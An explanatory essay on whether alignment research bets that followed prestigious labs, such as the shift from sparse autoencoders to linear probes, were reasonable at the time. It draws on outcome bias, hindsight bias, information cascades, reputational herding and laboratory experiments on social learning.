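# Prestige, herding and the claim that an alignment research bet was reasonable at the time

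## What it means to call a research bet reasonable at the time

AI alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Some of its methods change how a model behaves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Other methods, known as interpretability, examine a model's inner workings. A research bet is a commitment of time, money or staff to a method before anyone can be sure it will help. Many of these bets follow the lead of a respected laboratory or a well-known researcher. If the method then disappoints, a common defence is that the choice was reasonable given what people knew at the time.

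Suppose a junior researcher reads a leading laboratory's paper on a new way to interpret a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes while producing an answer) and spends a year on the method. Another team then compares the method with a much simpler one on a practical task, and the simpler one does better. A colleague says the year was a waste and anyone could have run the comparison at the start. The researcher replies that the choice was reasonable, because the best laboratory in the field had backed the method and nobody had yet shown it to fail.

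This researcher is invented, but the reversal happened. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. SAEs had done worse than linear probes, simple classifiers that detect one chosen concept, at spotting harmful requests in unfamiliar prompts. The team moved most of its effort away from SAEs and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (Tan, 2024) gives a junior researcher's view. Tan had joined what he calls "the nascent SAE bandwagon" and was leaving after six months of interpretability work. The post mostly lists what went wrong and does not defend the choice as reasonable.

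### Why alignment methods are hard to grade early

Researchers can seldom check an alignment method against known correct answers. For example, to check whether an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses, they would need an independent list of those concepts. Smith and colleagues point out that no such list exists, and they are unsure whether there are "true concepts" at all.

Researchers therefore rely on proxy scores, such as how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations, but these can mislead. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) found that in many settings common quality scores were about the same for a trained model as for one with random weights, which has learnt nothing.

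A better check is to compare the method with a baseline, a simpler method that it must beat, on a downstream task, which is a measurable task that matters apart from the method. This is easy to do badly. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) reported a negative result in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, but in a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe earlier promising results that kept disappearing whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They also admit that they had wanted the autoencoders to win. Even when a method clearly loses to the baseline, it is very hard, as Smith and colleagues say, to tell whether its flaw is fundamental or fixable. So in a method's first year or two, a newcomer has little direct evidence and is likely to rely most on other people's choices.

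### Judging the choice and judging the result

To call a research bet reasonable at the time is to judge it ex ante, by what the researcher could have known when making it, rather than ex post, by how it turned out. The two judgements can differ when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a method has a one-in-ten chance of working, and a year spent on it would be worth thirty years of routine research if it worked and nothing otherwise. The expected value of that year is 0.1 × 30 = 3 years of routine research, so the bet is better than a year of routine research even though it fails nine times in ten. Smith and colleagues reason similarly when they write that the field's large investment in autoencoders was most justified by the hope that the method would transform the rest of interpretability. The later defeat of that hope does not refute this kind of argument, though it is fair to ask where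 the estimate of the odds came from.

Judgments made in hindsight can also change. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that sparse autoencoders may be weak at acting on known concepts but especially good at finding concepts nobody was looking for. If they are right, the method's failures are limited to one class of task, and some of the bets on it have not yet produced all their results.

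Judging a bet by what a researcher could have known is stricter than judging it by what they knew, because a researcher can often gather more evidence before committing. In this case, they could have trained the linear probe first, which takes little compute. So the colleague who says that anyone could have run the comparison is criticizing the decision based on what could have been known at the time, even if the bad result prompted the criticism.

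### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

People tend to rate a decision by its result instead of by the information behind it, which is called outcome bias. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) is the classic demonstration. In its first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students saw this case twice, far apart in the list, once with a successful operation and once with a death. They rated the decision 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

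The gap averaged 0.70 points across all the matched pairs. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count, seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

Twenty students is a small sample, but the result has been replicated. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, fixing their analysis in advance and showing each person only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 participants said that the outcome should not count, compared with seven in eight in 1988, and even those 44 gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96). Perhaps many people who judge by results are applying a standard they believe in. Neither study included a group that heard no outcome, so we cannot tell how much of the gap is blame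 for failure and how much is credit for success.

Hindsight bias is a different mistake, in which people who know a result overestimate how predictable it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students a passage about the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Four other groups were each told that a different ending had happened, so three of them were misinformed. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage. Among the English-speaking students, those told no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, and those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%.

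Fischhoff ran the design six times, using four different events. In all 24 comparisons, people rated an ending as more likely when they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, and they still rated the supposed ending 9.2 points too high. The endings also changed which facts looked important. Readers who believed the British had won gave more weight to the line that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than readers who had heard no ending. Similarly, the caveats in an old research paper may look like plain warnings once the method has failed.

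The replication record here is weaker than for the bypass case. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures. One of the failures is *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. Fischhoff does report support from another kind of study, in which people forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the USSR and later tried to recall their forecasts. When they believed an event had occurred, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. Even so, nobody can say how large the bias is in a particular dispute about a research method. A dated proposal or notebook is better evidence of what someone expected than that person's memory, whether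 the person is the researcher or a critic who remembers having had doubts.

These biases are the reason to consider the defence. The junior researcher's colleagues know that the method lost. They will probably judge the choice more harshly for that alone, and they may also overestimate how foreseeable the loss was. Fischhoff calls it unfair and self-defeating to castigate people who erred in a fallible system without admitting that it is fallible and trying to improve it.

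Baron and Hershey's experiments support only part of what a defender might want. Their students were given everything relevant that the physician knew, but outside the laboratory a judge usually lacks some of that information. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is then fair evidence of a bad decision, particularly if the decision maker has a motive to misdescribe what they knew. A researcher who wants protection from outcome bias therefore has to say what information the choice rested on. Results are also fair evidence about the next choice of the same kind, so a run of disappointing methods from one source is a reason to trust that source less.

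### What a follower knew

The junior researcher's case is harder than the physician's, because the physician had a mortality rate. The researcher may have had a private signal, meaning evidence gathered or worked out independently of what others chose, or may have known only what others had chosen. In the latter case, "reasonable given what I knew" means "reasonable given who else was doing it". That might still be enough, since other people can know things that a newcomer does not. Philosophers disagree about when a choice is justified by deference, which means adopting a view because someone else holds it, without having checked the reasons. But the researcher would be making a different claim from the physician's, and it needs a different defence.

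How the influence reached the researcher also matters. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a retrospective by agarriga, credits much of the popularity of autoencoders to the charisma of Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and to the number of young people Nanda was mentoring. It also mentions a demonstration in which the AI company Anthropic amplified a single feature inside its chatbot, which made the model talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. This is one researcher's recollection and not a measurement, but it distinguishes the influence of a prominent researcher from the influence of a striking result.

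A laboratory with a good reputation may have computing power and unpublished results that outsiders lack, so its choice of method is some evidence for that method. But it may also choose a method because it suits its own staff and machines, which is no reason for a student elsewhere to do the same. The bridge demonstration provided evidence beyond reputation, because anyone could see that a feature could steer a model, but it did not show that the method beat a simpler one. A reputation may also be partly luck. In another of their experiments, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing decks of cards on behalf of both of them. Chance settled every draw, yet after wins 18 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and 1 became less willing, while after losses 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing.

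A named person's endorsement is another route, with the advantage that one can ask the person for reasons. It often comes with an offer of a position. Tan and those who led the probing study all worked under Nanda at MATS, a programme that connects new researchers with mentors in 12-week cohorts. Choosing a mentor's topic can be sensible because the supervision will be better, but better supervision is not evidence that the method works. An endorser may also scrutinise the work. Nanda suggested the check that removed one of the autoencoders' apparent advantages in Kantamneni and colleagues' project, and he also co-wrote the Google DeepMind report.

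The number of researchers who adopt a method overstates the evidence in its favour if most of them read the same paper or had the same mentor. In an information cascade, each person rationally ignores a private signal because earlier choices outweigh it, so later adopters add no evidence.

The people who offer the defence also differ in their positions. A method's originator has nobody to copy, so whether the bet was reasonable depends on the originator's own argument and how soon they tested it. An informed early adopter has seen that argument, can say what was convincing in it, and may have tried the method on something small. Tan seems closer to this second position, despite the word "bandwagon". A specific research result persuaded Tan, who then built tools and ran experiments on it. Tan left after disappointing findings, when optimism in the field was, by Tan's account, still rising.

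Nobody can assess the claim that a bet was reasonable "at the time" without a date. Someone who took up autoencoders in the summer of 2025 could read several negative results that did not exist in 2023. A late follower has the most public evidence to draw on, but may have used less of it than anyone. Joining late is not a fault in itself. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* allows that further work on autoencoders is reasonable for people who have a direction they believe is promising, and such a person has a private signal. The hypothetical junior researcher may have had none. If they spent the year on autoencoders because a laboratory had published, and never looked for a reason of their own or tried the simple classifier, the colleague's complaint would apply equally if the method had succeeded.

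## Models of when following others is rational

A researcher who copies a leading laboratory with no evidence of their own may still be making a sensible bet, because the laboratory probably had some evidence. In the early 1990s, economists began to work out when this inference is sound. They found that even if every follower reasons correctly, the crowd can end up knowing little more than its first few members did. In other models, people copy to protect their reputation or to fit in, which makes their choice harder to defend.

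### The cascade model

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a queue of people who decide in turn whether to adopt something. The net benefit of adopting is the same for everyone, but nobody knows whether it is positive. Each person has a private signal that is right more often than not, and can see the choices of everyone ahead of them but not their signals.

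Suppose a new alignment method is equally likely to be good or bad. Each researcher has a private signal about it, perhaps from a small trial, that is right 70% of the time. Researchers adopt the method if it seems more likely to be good than bad, and follow their own signal if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The first researcher has only their own signal, so their choice reveals it. The second researcher therefore knows two signals. If the two agree, the second researcher follows them. If they conflict, they cancel out and the second researcher goes with their own. Either way, the second choice reveals the second researcher's signal.

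Now suppose both of them adopted the method and the third researcher's signal is unfavourable. It cancels one of the two favourable signals and leaves the other, so the method still has a 70% chance of being good. The third researcher should adopt it whatever their own signal is. The fourth researcher knows this, so they learn nothing from the third researcher's choice and are in the same position, as is everyone after them. This is called an information cascade.

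If the first two researchers disagree, their signals cancel and the third is in the same position as the first. A cascade begins as soon as one choice leads by two. A pair of signals is right both times with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and wrong both times with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the chance that a cascade is wrong is 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. Cascades also tend to start early. A pair of signals disagrees with probability 0.42, so the chance that ten researchers choose without starting a cascade is 0.42⁵, or about 1.3%. The chance of error stays at 16% however many people then join, so the hundredth adopter has no more reason for confidence than the third.

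Following is still the right choice for each researcher, since one who relied on a 70% signal alone would be wrong 30% of the time. But the group loses information, because most signals in a cascade never affect anyone's choice, so nobody else can learn from them. If a hundred researchers each announced an independent 70% signal, the majority would be wrong about once in 100,000 cases.

The 16% figure depends on how people settle a tie. In the original model, a person with balanced evidence tosses a coin, so the second adopter may have had an unfavourable signal. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of this work, gives the chance of a correct cascade under this rule as p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)], where p is the accuracy of each signal. At 70% accuracy the chance is about 75%, so about one cascade in four is wrong.

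Abhijit Banerjee published a related model in the same year, which the survey also describes. In this model, the right answer is a single point between 0 and 1, and people gain only if they pick it exactly. Some people have no signal. Others have one that is either exactly right or pure noise, and they cannot tell which. An earlier person's choice may be exactly right, but a point close to it is almost certainly wrong. People who see that choice therefore have no reason to adjust it slightly towards their own signal, so an early mistake can last.

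Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that tonsil removal may have spread as a cascade. Surgeons operated on millions of children without controlled studies to support the practice, and around 1970 the operation was six times as common in New England as in Sweden. The example doesn't test the model, since other influences on the surgeons could have produced the same pattern. The 1992 paper also briefly discusses science. Even physicists can examine the evidence for only a few of the major theories, so the economists expected a theory's adoption to depend on the reputation of its early supporters.

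### When the first mover is better informed

Prestige is standing that leads others to give a person's or laboratory's choices extra weight. A cascade model can represent it as a belief that the first mover has a more accurate signal. Suppose the first mover is a laboratory whose signal is right 90% of the time, and the next researcher has a contrary signal that is right 70% of the time. The laboratory's choice puts the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of the method it chose. The contrary signal multiplies these odds by 3/7, which leaves 27 to 7, or about a 79% chance that the laboratory is right.

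The second researcher should therefore copy the first. Because they would have copied whichever signal they received, the third researcher learns nothing from their choice and copies too. The choices of a hundred adopters then reflect only the first researcher's signal, and all hundred are wrong together 10% of the time.

That is better than the 16% error rate in a queue of equals, so a leader with much better evidence helps followers, but one with only slightly better evidence harms them. If the first researcher's signal were right 71% of the time, the second would still copy the first, and the whole queue would be wrong 29% of the time. In this example, the leader's accuracy has to exceed about 84% before the followers gain from having a leader. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove more generally that later people do better when the first person is slightly less accurate than they are, rather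 than slightly more accurate.

The best-informed person is also likely to move first. A survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes models in which people can wait and watch others, and those with the most accurate signals gain least from waiting. In one such model, everyone waits until the best-informed person acts, and then they all follow at once. A research field might look the same from outside if the laboratory with the most computing power published first and dozens of groups adopted its method within months.

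All of this assumes that followers know how accurate the leader is. If they think the laboratory is right 90% of the time but it is right only 70% of the time, they still copy it and are wrong 30% of the time. Each would have done equally well by relying on their own small trial. A researcher who says "the best laboratory had backed it" is relying on an estimate of how often that laboratory chooses methods that turn out well. The laboratory's fame or skill at building models may be a poor guide to that rate.

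### Discounting endorsements that depend on each other

Most cases are less extreme than a pure cascade. Twenty people who endorse a method may have read the same paper, but some of them will also have tried the method. A standard statistical formula gives a rough estimate of how much evidence their agreement provides.

Suppose n people each estimate a method's value, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two people have correlation r. The variance of their average estimate is then (1 + (n − 1)r) / n times the variance of one person's estimate, compared with 1/n times if the estimates were independent. Their average is therefore as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. For 20 endorsers and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20 / 10.5, or about two independent estimates.

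| Endorsers | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1 |

As n grows, the result approaches 1/r. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of endorsers can count for more than two.

The correlation that matters is between people's errors, not their opinions. If twenty careful people test a good method separately, most will agree because the method is good, and their agreement needs no discount. The discount is for shared sources of error, such as a common mentor or a benchmark that overstates the method's performance. Nobody has measured r for endorsements in alignment research, and the formula fits numerical estimates better than yes-or-no choices. Its practical use is to draw attention to how many endorsers ran their own tests.

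People who skip this step, a mistake economists call correlation neglect, can become far too confident. In the 70% example, a newcomer who sees 20 adopters and treats each choice as an independent signal would put the odds in the method's favour at (7/3)²⁰, or about 23 million to one. If the adopters were in a cascade from the start, the correct odds are (7/3)², a little over five to one. Rational followers know that their cascade rests on little evidence, so they are ready to leave it. In models with correlation neglect, which Bikhchandani and colleagues review, the crowd can become almost certain of something false.

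### What breaks a cascade

Because a cascade among equals rests on a lead of two signals, a little public evidence can end it. Suppose someone publishes a contrary result as reliable as one private signal. The lead falls to one, so the next researcher with an unfavourable signal has balanced evidence and no longer ignores that signal. This is true however many people had joined the cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for signals that are right 75% of the time. The chance of ending in the correct cascade was 81% without public results. It rose to 86% with an average of one public result per thousand people, and to 98% with ten.

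A cascade behind a prestigious leader is harder to break. If the laboratory's signal is right 90% of the time, a researcher who has a contrary 70% signal and reads one contrary public result of the same quality still faces odds of 81 to 49 in the laboratory's favour. Private signals matter again only after two such public results. A field that trusts one laboratory heavily will therefore respond more slowly to negative results, which is rational if the trust is deserved.

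A well-informed latecomer can also end a cascade. If everyone else's private signal is 70% reliable, someone whose own evidence is more than about 84% reliable should follow it even when it contradicts the crowd. Others can learn from that choice if they know how good the person's evidence is. It therefore helps if the best-informed people speak last. The judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority.

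Sharing the reasons behind choices helps the most. If each researcher could see every earlier signal as well as every earlier choice, the group would almost surely settle on the right answer. Even a few researchers can gain a lot by sharing their signals. Suppose three researchers each have an independent unfavourable signal about the method that the 90% laboratory has backed. Acting alone, each should copy the laboratory. If they pool their signals, the odds in the method's favour fall to 243 to 343, a probability of about 41%, and all three should decline.

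Partial sharing is less reliable. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that wrong cascades can still last forever if each person learns only the previous person's signal, or if asking about someone's reasons has even a small cost. People can also settle on the worse option when they see how adopted options turn out. In one of their examples, one option gains or loses 1 and another gains or loses 2. If the early evidence favours the first option and it gains 1, people may stay with it and never try the second, which might have gained 2. Researchers can likewise publish one success after another with a method and never learn that an untested alternative would have done better.

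### How well the assumptions fit research

In the cascade model, people see others' choices but not their reasons. Research papers contain reasons, so a strict cascade is less likely in research than among, say, diners choosing between two restaurants. But researchers mostly see the reasons of those who adopted a method, because people who try one and drop it often publish nothing. The survey describes a model in which people know how many others have adopted, but not how many have declined or their own place in the order of decisions. In that model, a cascade can only favour adoption, and in a large population one is certain to start whether the option is good or bad.

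In the model, each person also makes a single yes-or-no choice, whereas a researcher can usually try a method for two weeks before giving it a year. When choices are more finely graded, observers can infer more about the evidence behind them, and cascades become rarer or less harmful. Choosing a thesis topic or hiring someone is closer to the all-or-nothing choice in the model.

A method is also worth more to some researchers than to others, and its value can rise as others build tools for it or fall as they use up the easy results. These effects can make it sensible for researchers to spread across several methods, even if they agree about which one is best.

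Another assumption is that private signals take no effort to get. Suppose instead that a trial takes some effort, and that the first researcher has adopted the method on a signal that is 70% reliable. An equally reliable trial by a second researcher could at most balance the first result, so it cannot improve their choice. It is therefore rational for them to copy the first researcher without looking for evidence. The same is true for everyone after them, so the whole group relies on one signal that is wrong 30% of the time.

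The conclusion changes if a better check is available. If a test is right 90% of the time, using it raises the second researcher's accuracy from 70% to 90%. If a wrong choice wastes a year, the test saves a fifth of a year on average, so it is worth running if it takes less than about ten weeks. Following the leader is therefore a good excuse for not checking only when the available checks took too much time or money, or were less reliable than the leader's choice. A simple baseline on the task is often quick and inexpensive to run, and at least as reliable as the leader's choice.

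The accuracies in these examples are invented. They make the reasoning exact, but we can't use them to estimate how often alignment researchers are in a cascade. Testing whether real people weigh signals this way takes laboratory experiments.

### Copying to protect a reputation

In the cascade model, people copy others because they want to choose well. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers may also mimic other managers, and ignore substantive information of their own, because they worry about their standing in the labour market. In this model, called reputational herding, people copy others because being wrong along with others damages their reputation less than being wrong alone.

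Their model has two kinds of manager. Able managers receive informative signals and the rest receive noise, but nobody, including the managers, knows who is which. Employers judge a manager by comparing the manager's choice with its result and with other managers' choices. Able managers tend to see the same evidence, so they tend to be wrong together when that evidence is misleading.

Suppose that half of all researchers are able. An able researcher's signal is right 80% of the time, and two able researchers always get the same signal. Everyone else's signal is a coin toss. Two researchers choose in turn, and employers assume that each follows their own signal. Afterwards, employers should rate the second researcher like this:

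| Result for the second researcher | Chance that they are able |
|---|---|
| Right, along with the first | 65% |
| Right, while the first was wrong | 53% |
| Wrong, along with the first | 46% |
| Wrong, while the first was right | 13% |

Suppose a second researcher's signal conflicts with the first researcher's choice. The method is equally likely to be good or bad, so the second researcher's rating would be 33% on average if they dissented and about 56% if they copied. They therefore copy. Employers may realise that everybody in this position copies, in which case they learn nothing from agreement and the rating stays at the original 50%, which is still higher than the 33% from dissenting.

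The researcher guarding their reputation would copy others even if the method were a bad bet. Suppose a good method gains a year of progress, a bad one wastes a year and a half, and conflicting signals make the two equally likely. Adopting the method then loses a quarter of a year on average. A person in the cascade model would decline, because they care about the result.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that reputational herding can occur even if able people don't make the same mistakes. Scharfstein and Stein had claimed that shared mistakes were necessary, which is true only in a special case. Once the first choice makes one answer look more likely, the second person wants to appear to have received the signal that supports it, because able people are more often right. The second person may therefore copy the first even if their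 signals are independent, though shared mistakes strengthen the effect.

The correction makes reputational herding more widespread, but Ottaviani and Sørensen also explain that people who know they are able have a reason to stand out. Some go too far, and people with little ability contradict their predecessors to look able. Those who know least about their own ability, which would include many newcomers, are the most likely to copy. In one version of the model, herding is also more likely when the first mover has a better reputation.

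This affects how readily a field should accept that a failed bet was reasonable at the time. Suppose supervisors and funders excuse anyone who failed while following a respected laboratory. In the example, a researcher who is wrong along with others then stays at 50% instead of falling to 46%, while one who is wrong alone still falls to 13%. This makes copying safer and gives the next newcomer with doubts more reason to keep quiet about them. The excuse can have this effect even when it is fair to the person who offers it. Evaluators could limit the damage by asking followers what evidence they had, and by excusing a lone failure just as readily when the researcher can show a good argument or a promising trial.

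### Conforming against one's own judgement

Some people simply prefer to do what their colleagues do. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, give the example of Charles Maitland, physician to the English aristocrat Lady Mary Wortley Montagu. In Turkey in the early eighteenth century, Maitland oversaw the inoculation of Montagu's son against smallpox and knew that the practice worked, but back in England he was reluctant to perform it in front of other physicians.

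In their model, scientists choose between two methods, one of which succeeds 50% of the time and the other slightly more often. They start with random opinions, keep trying the method they have chosen, and share all their results with their neighbours in a network. A scientist values method A at

k(a − b) + (expected success rate of A),

where a and b are the numbers of neighbours now using A and B, and k is the weight that the scientist gives to agreement. The value of method B follows the same pattern, with a and b exchanged.

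Suppose a scientist believes that A succeeds 50% of the time and B 55%. Four neighbours use A and one uses B. If k is 0.1, A is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.50 = 0.80 and B is worth 0.1 × (−3) + 0.55 = 0.25. The scientist uses A while believing that B is better. The neighbours then see only results for A from this scientist, so the better-informed opinion does not spread.

Weatherall and O'Connor ran the model with ten scientists in random networks and a better method that succeeds 55% of the time. With almost no conformity, the whole group ended up using the better method in 96% of runs. When k, the weight on conformity, was 0.1, this fell to 55% of runs. When k was 1, all ten scientists chose the same method in 99% of runs, but they all believed it was the better one in only about 16%. Groups did worse when they had more methods to choose from. With five methods and a k of 0.5, they settled on the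 best one in 19% of runs, about as often as if they had picked at random, compared with over 88% without conformity.

These failures happen even though the scientists share their evidence openly, which would end an information cascade. Conformity can help in other conditions. Weatherall and O'Connor cite a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which people hear their neighbours' opinions but not the evidence, and following the majority then combines what each of them knows. In Weatherall and O'Connor's own model, conformity does less harm when one method is clearly better than the other. Every link in their networks carries influence in both directions, so the model has no equivalent of a famous researcher whom others follow and who follows nobody.

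A follower in a cascade can defend the choice as reasonable given what they knew, but Maitland could not, because Maitland knew better. Someone in Maitland's position may have a sound career reason for the choice, but that gives nobody else a reason to think well of the method. An outsider will struggle to tell the two cases apart, since cascades and conformity can produce very similar patterns of behaviour. Private notes or messages from the time would be better evidence than a count of adopters.

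### When apparent success is misleading

A careful follower might ignore fame and popularity and copy only what seems to work. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, tested this policy in 2,301 simulations. In each run, 20 to 200 simulated scientists measured an artificial world with patches of regular structure amid random noise. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network fitted to the data. Scientists swapped data and copied parts of one another's networks, and runs differed in how strongly the scientists preferred to copy the theories that looked most successful.

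The scientists could see only perceived success, which is how well a theory fits the data already collected. Louis and Dubova could also measure actual success, which is how well the theory predicts fresh samples from the artificial world. They report that scientists overrated their theories whether or not they copied, and did so more in more complex worlds. The size of the gap between perceived and actual success is hard to interpret, because the paper describes the first as an absolute error and the second as a percentage error. Comparing actual success between communities avoids this problem.

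In those comparisons, a stronger preference for successful-looking theories had almost no correlation with average actual success (−0.05). It correlated with better theories in the bottom quarter (0.36) and worse ones in the top quarter (−0.57). Scientists dropped their poorest theories and adopted better ones, but they also became more alike and explored less. Even when a strongly success-biased community was good at recognising its best theories, its top quarter had a median error of about 88, compared with 68 in communities without the bias.

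Louis and Dubova then had a program search for the social habits that would make theories look most successful. It converged on strong copying of apparent success and the most flexible theories allowed. Flexible theories can fit the noise in old data and then fail on new data. Near the end of the search, the chosen communities ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success and the 32nd for actual success, compared with communities with random settings.

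The cascade model omits this danger. In that model, each signal is right more often than not, and a wrong cascade results from bad luck in the first few draws. In the simulations, the measure that everyone consults can itself be faulty, and people who copy the top scorers spread the fault. Something similar could happen with the quality scores for sparse autoencoders that came out about the same for trained and random models. Saying that a method "was scoring well at the time" is a better defence than citing only a famous name, but how much better depends on whether anyone had checked what the score measured.

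Louis and Dubova deliberately left prestige out of their model, and they suspect that real reputations are an even noisier guide than apparent performance. They also warn that their results may not apply much to real science. The outcomes depend on the structure of the artificial world, and all the scientists in a run had the same copying habits and could hold only one theory at a time. The simulations do suggest why copying success can look good to those who do it. The scientists with the worst theories gained from it, and a newcomer may well start out among them.

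## Experiments on popularity, prestige and judgement

In the cascade model, people ignore their own evidence as soon as earlier choices outweigh it. Economists can test this in a laboratory because they control what each participant knows and can work out the best choice. Other experimenters have changed how popular a song appears to be, or whose name is on a paper, and recorded how people responded. People often copy others, but they also often make the opposite mistake of trusting their own evidence too much.

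### Cascades in the laboratory

In the standard experiment, participants take turns guessing which of two urns the experimenter is using. Each participant sees a private draw from the urn and knows the earlier guesses, but not the earlier draws. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, paid people for correct guesses in this game. Rational cascades formed in most periods where the early guesses made them possible.

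People can therefore behave as the model predicts, but *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) found that they often follow others too little. It pooled 13 experiments of this kind, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants. When participants would have earned more by following others against their own signal, they usually failed to do so. The average participant went against their own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were greater than 2 to 1, whereas someone trying to earn as much as possible would do so at anything better than even odds.

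Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment with the same title, argued that this overstates the bias. Participants knew how reliable their signals were, but Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability from the actual draws. Chance variation in those draws can make sensible people look irrational. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the analysis with the true values, using a dataset that was about 95% the same. They found that the average participant switched once the chance that their signal was wrong reached 61%, rather than 68%. Participants followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, compared with 44% in the original analysis, and earned 87% of what the best choices would have paid. When their own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92% of the time.

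The correction reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The same three economists also ran a single experiment with almost 20,000 observations and found hardly any bias towards people's own signals, so the size of the bias seems to depend on the setting.

Even a modest bias of this kind can help the group. Suppose each researcher's signal about a new method is right 60% of the time. If two researchers have adopted the method and a third has an unfavourable signal, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in the method's favour, so the third should copy them. On either estimate of the threshold, the average participant would instead follow their own signal, so their choice would still reveal it to everyone after them. If everyone behaved like this, a cascade would need a lead of three instead of two, and it would be wrong about 23% of the time instead of 31%. The third researcher would do worse, however, because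 declining the method in that position is right only 40% of the time.

In *The Wisdom Of Others*, a blog post on Weizsäcker's results, the economist Hanson suggests another reason to rely on one's own evidence, which is that copying others can make a person look unsure of their analysis. Concern for reputation can therefore push people away from the crowd as well as towards it, as Ottaviani and Sørensen's model also allows.

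### Why people discount what others find

In the urn game, people might ignore earlier guesses because they doubt that the guessers reasoned well. Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) removed this reason in *Not Learning from Others*. They asked 500 people in Chennai, India, to guess how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. In some rounds, each person made two sets of draws. In others, a partner made one of the two sets, and the pair could talk freely before guessing. Partners shared their earnings equally, so neither had a reason to hide anything.

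People's guesses responded 54% less to their partner's draws than to their own, although both were equally informative. The gap was 87% when the experimenter told people what their partner had drawn, so poor communication did not explain it. In a second experiment, with 292 people, participants who sat beside their partner and watched the draws still gave them 41% less weight than their own.

The gap was much smaller online. Among 4,489 people in Britain and the United States, participants gave a partner's draws 17% less weight than their own. Afterwards, 77% said they had treated both sets of draws the same, but even they gave their partner's draws 15% less weight. The bias seems to come partly from the effort of finding something out. When participants clicked a button to make their own draws, they discounted their partner's by 17% to 19%. When their own draws appeared on the screen without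 a click, the discount was 4%, which could have been chance.

These experiments count against the simplest account of herding, in which people readily give up what they know to do what others do. However, the experiments gave every participant a private signal, while the hypothetical junior researcher had never tested the method and so had no evidence of their own to overweight. That bias would matter more after a year of training autoencoders, when the researcher may give too little weight to another team's finding that a linear probe does better.

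### When a crowd outweighs good evidence

People with unusually good evidence sometimes make the opposite mistake. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) had seven participants guess in public, one after another, using private signals that were right 67% of the time. Eight others watched these guesses and then made their own in private, using signals that were right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time.

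Participants with an 86% signal should always have followed it. Because the public guessers copied one another, even a long row of identical guesses contained at most as much evidence as two signals. Two 67% signals give odds of 4 to 1, and one 86% signal gives odds of 6 to 1 the other way. But once the guesses against their signal outnumbered those for it by at least four, the average participant with an 86% signal sided with the majority. These participants would have earned more without seeing the other guesses.

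Correlation neglect could explain this. A person who treats four guesses as four independent signals would put the odds at 16 to 1, which outweighs the 6 to 1 from their own signal. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in an experiment where participants saw other people's signals instead of their guesses. Participants with the weakest signals, however, relied on them too much. The private guessers divided almost equally into people who learnt well from others, people who copied too much and people who copied too little.

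Copying does the most damage to a research field when the best-informed people do it. A well-informed latecomer can end a cascade, but only by acting on their own evidence. A researcher who runs a careful comparison and then disregards the result because dozens of groups have adopted the method may be making the same mistake as the participants with 86% signals.

### Popular songs and their parallel histories

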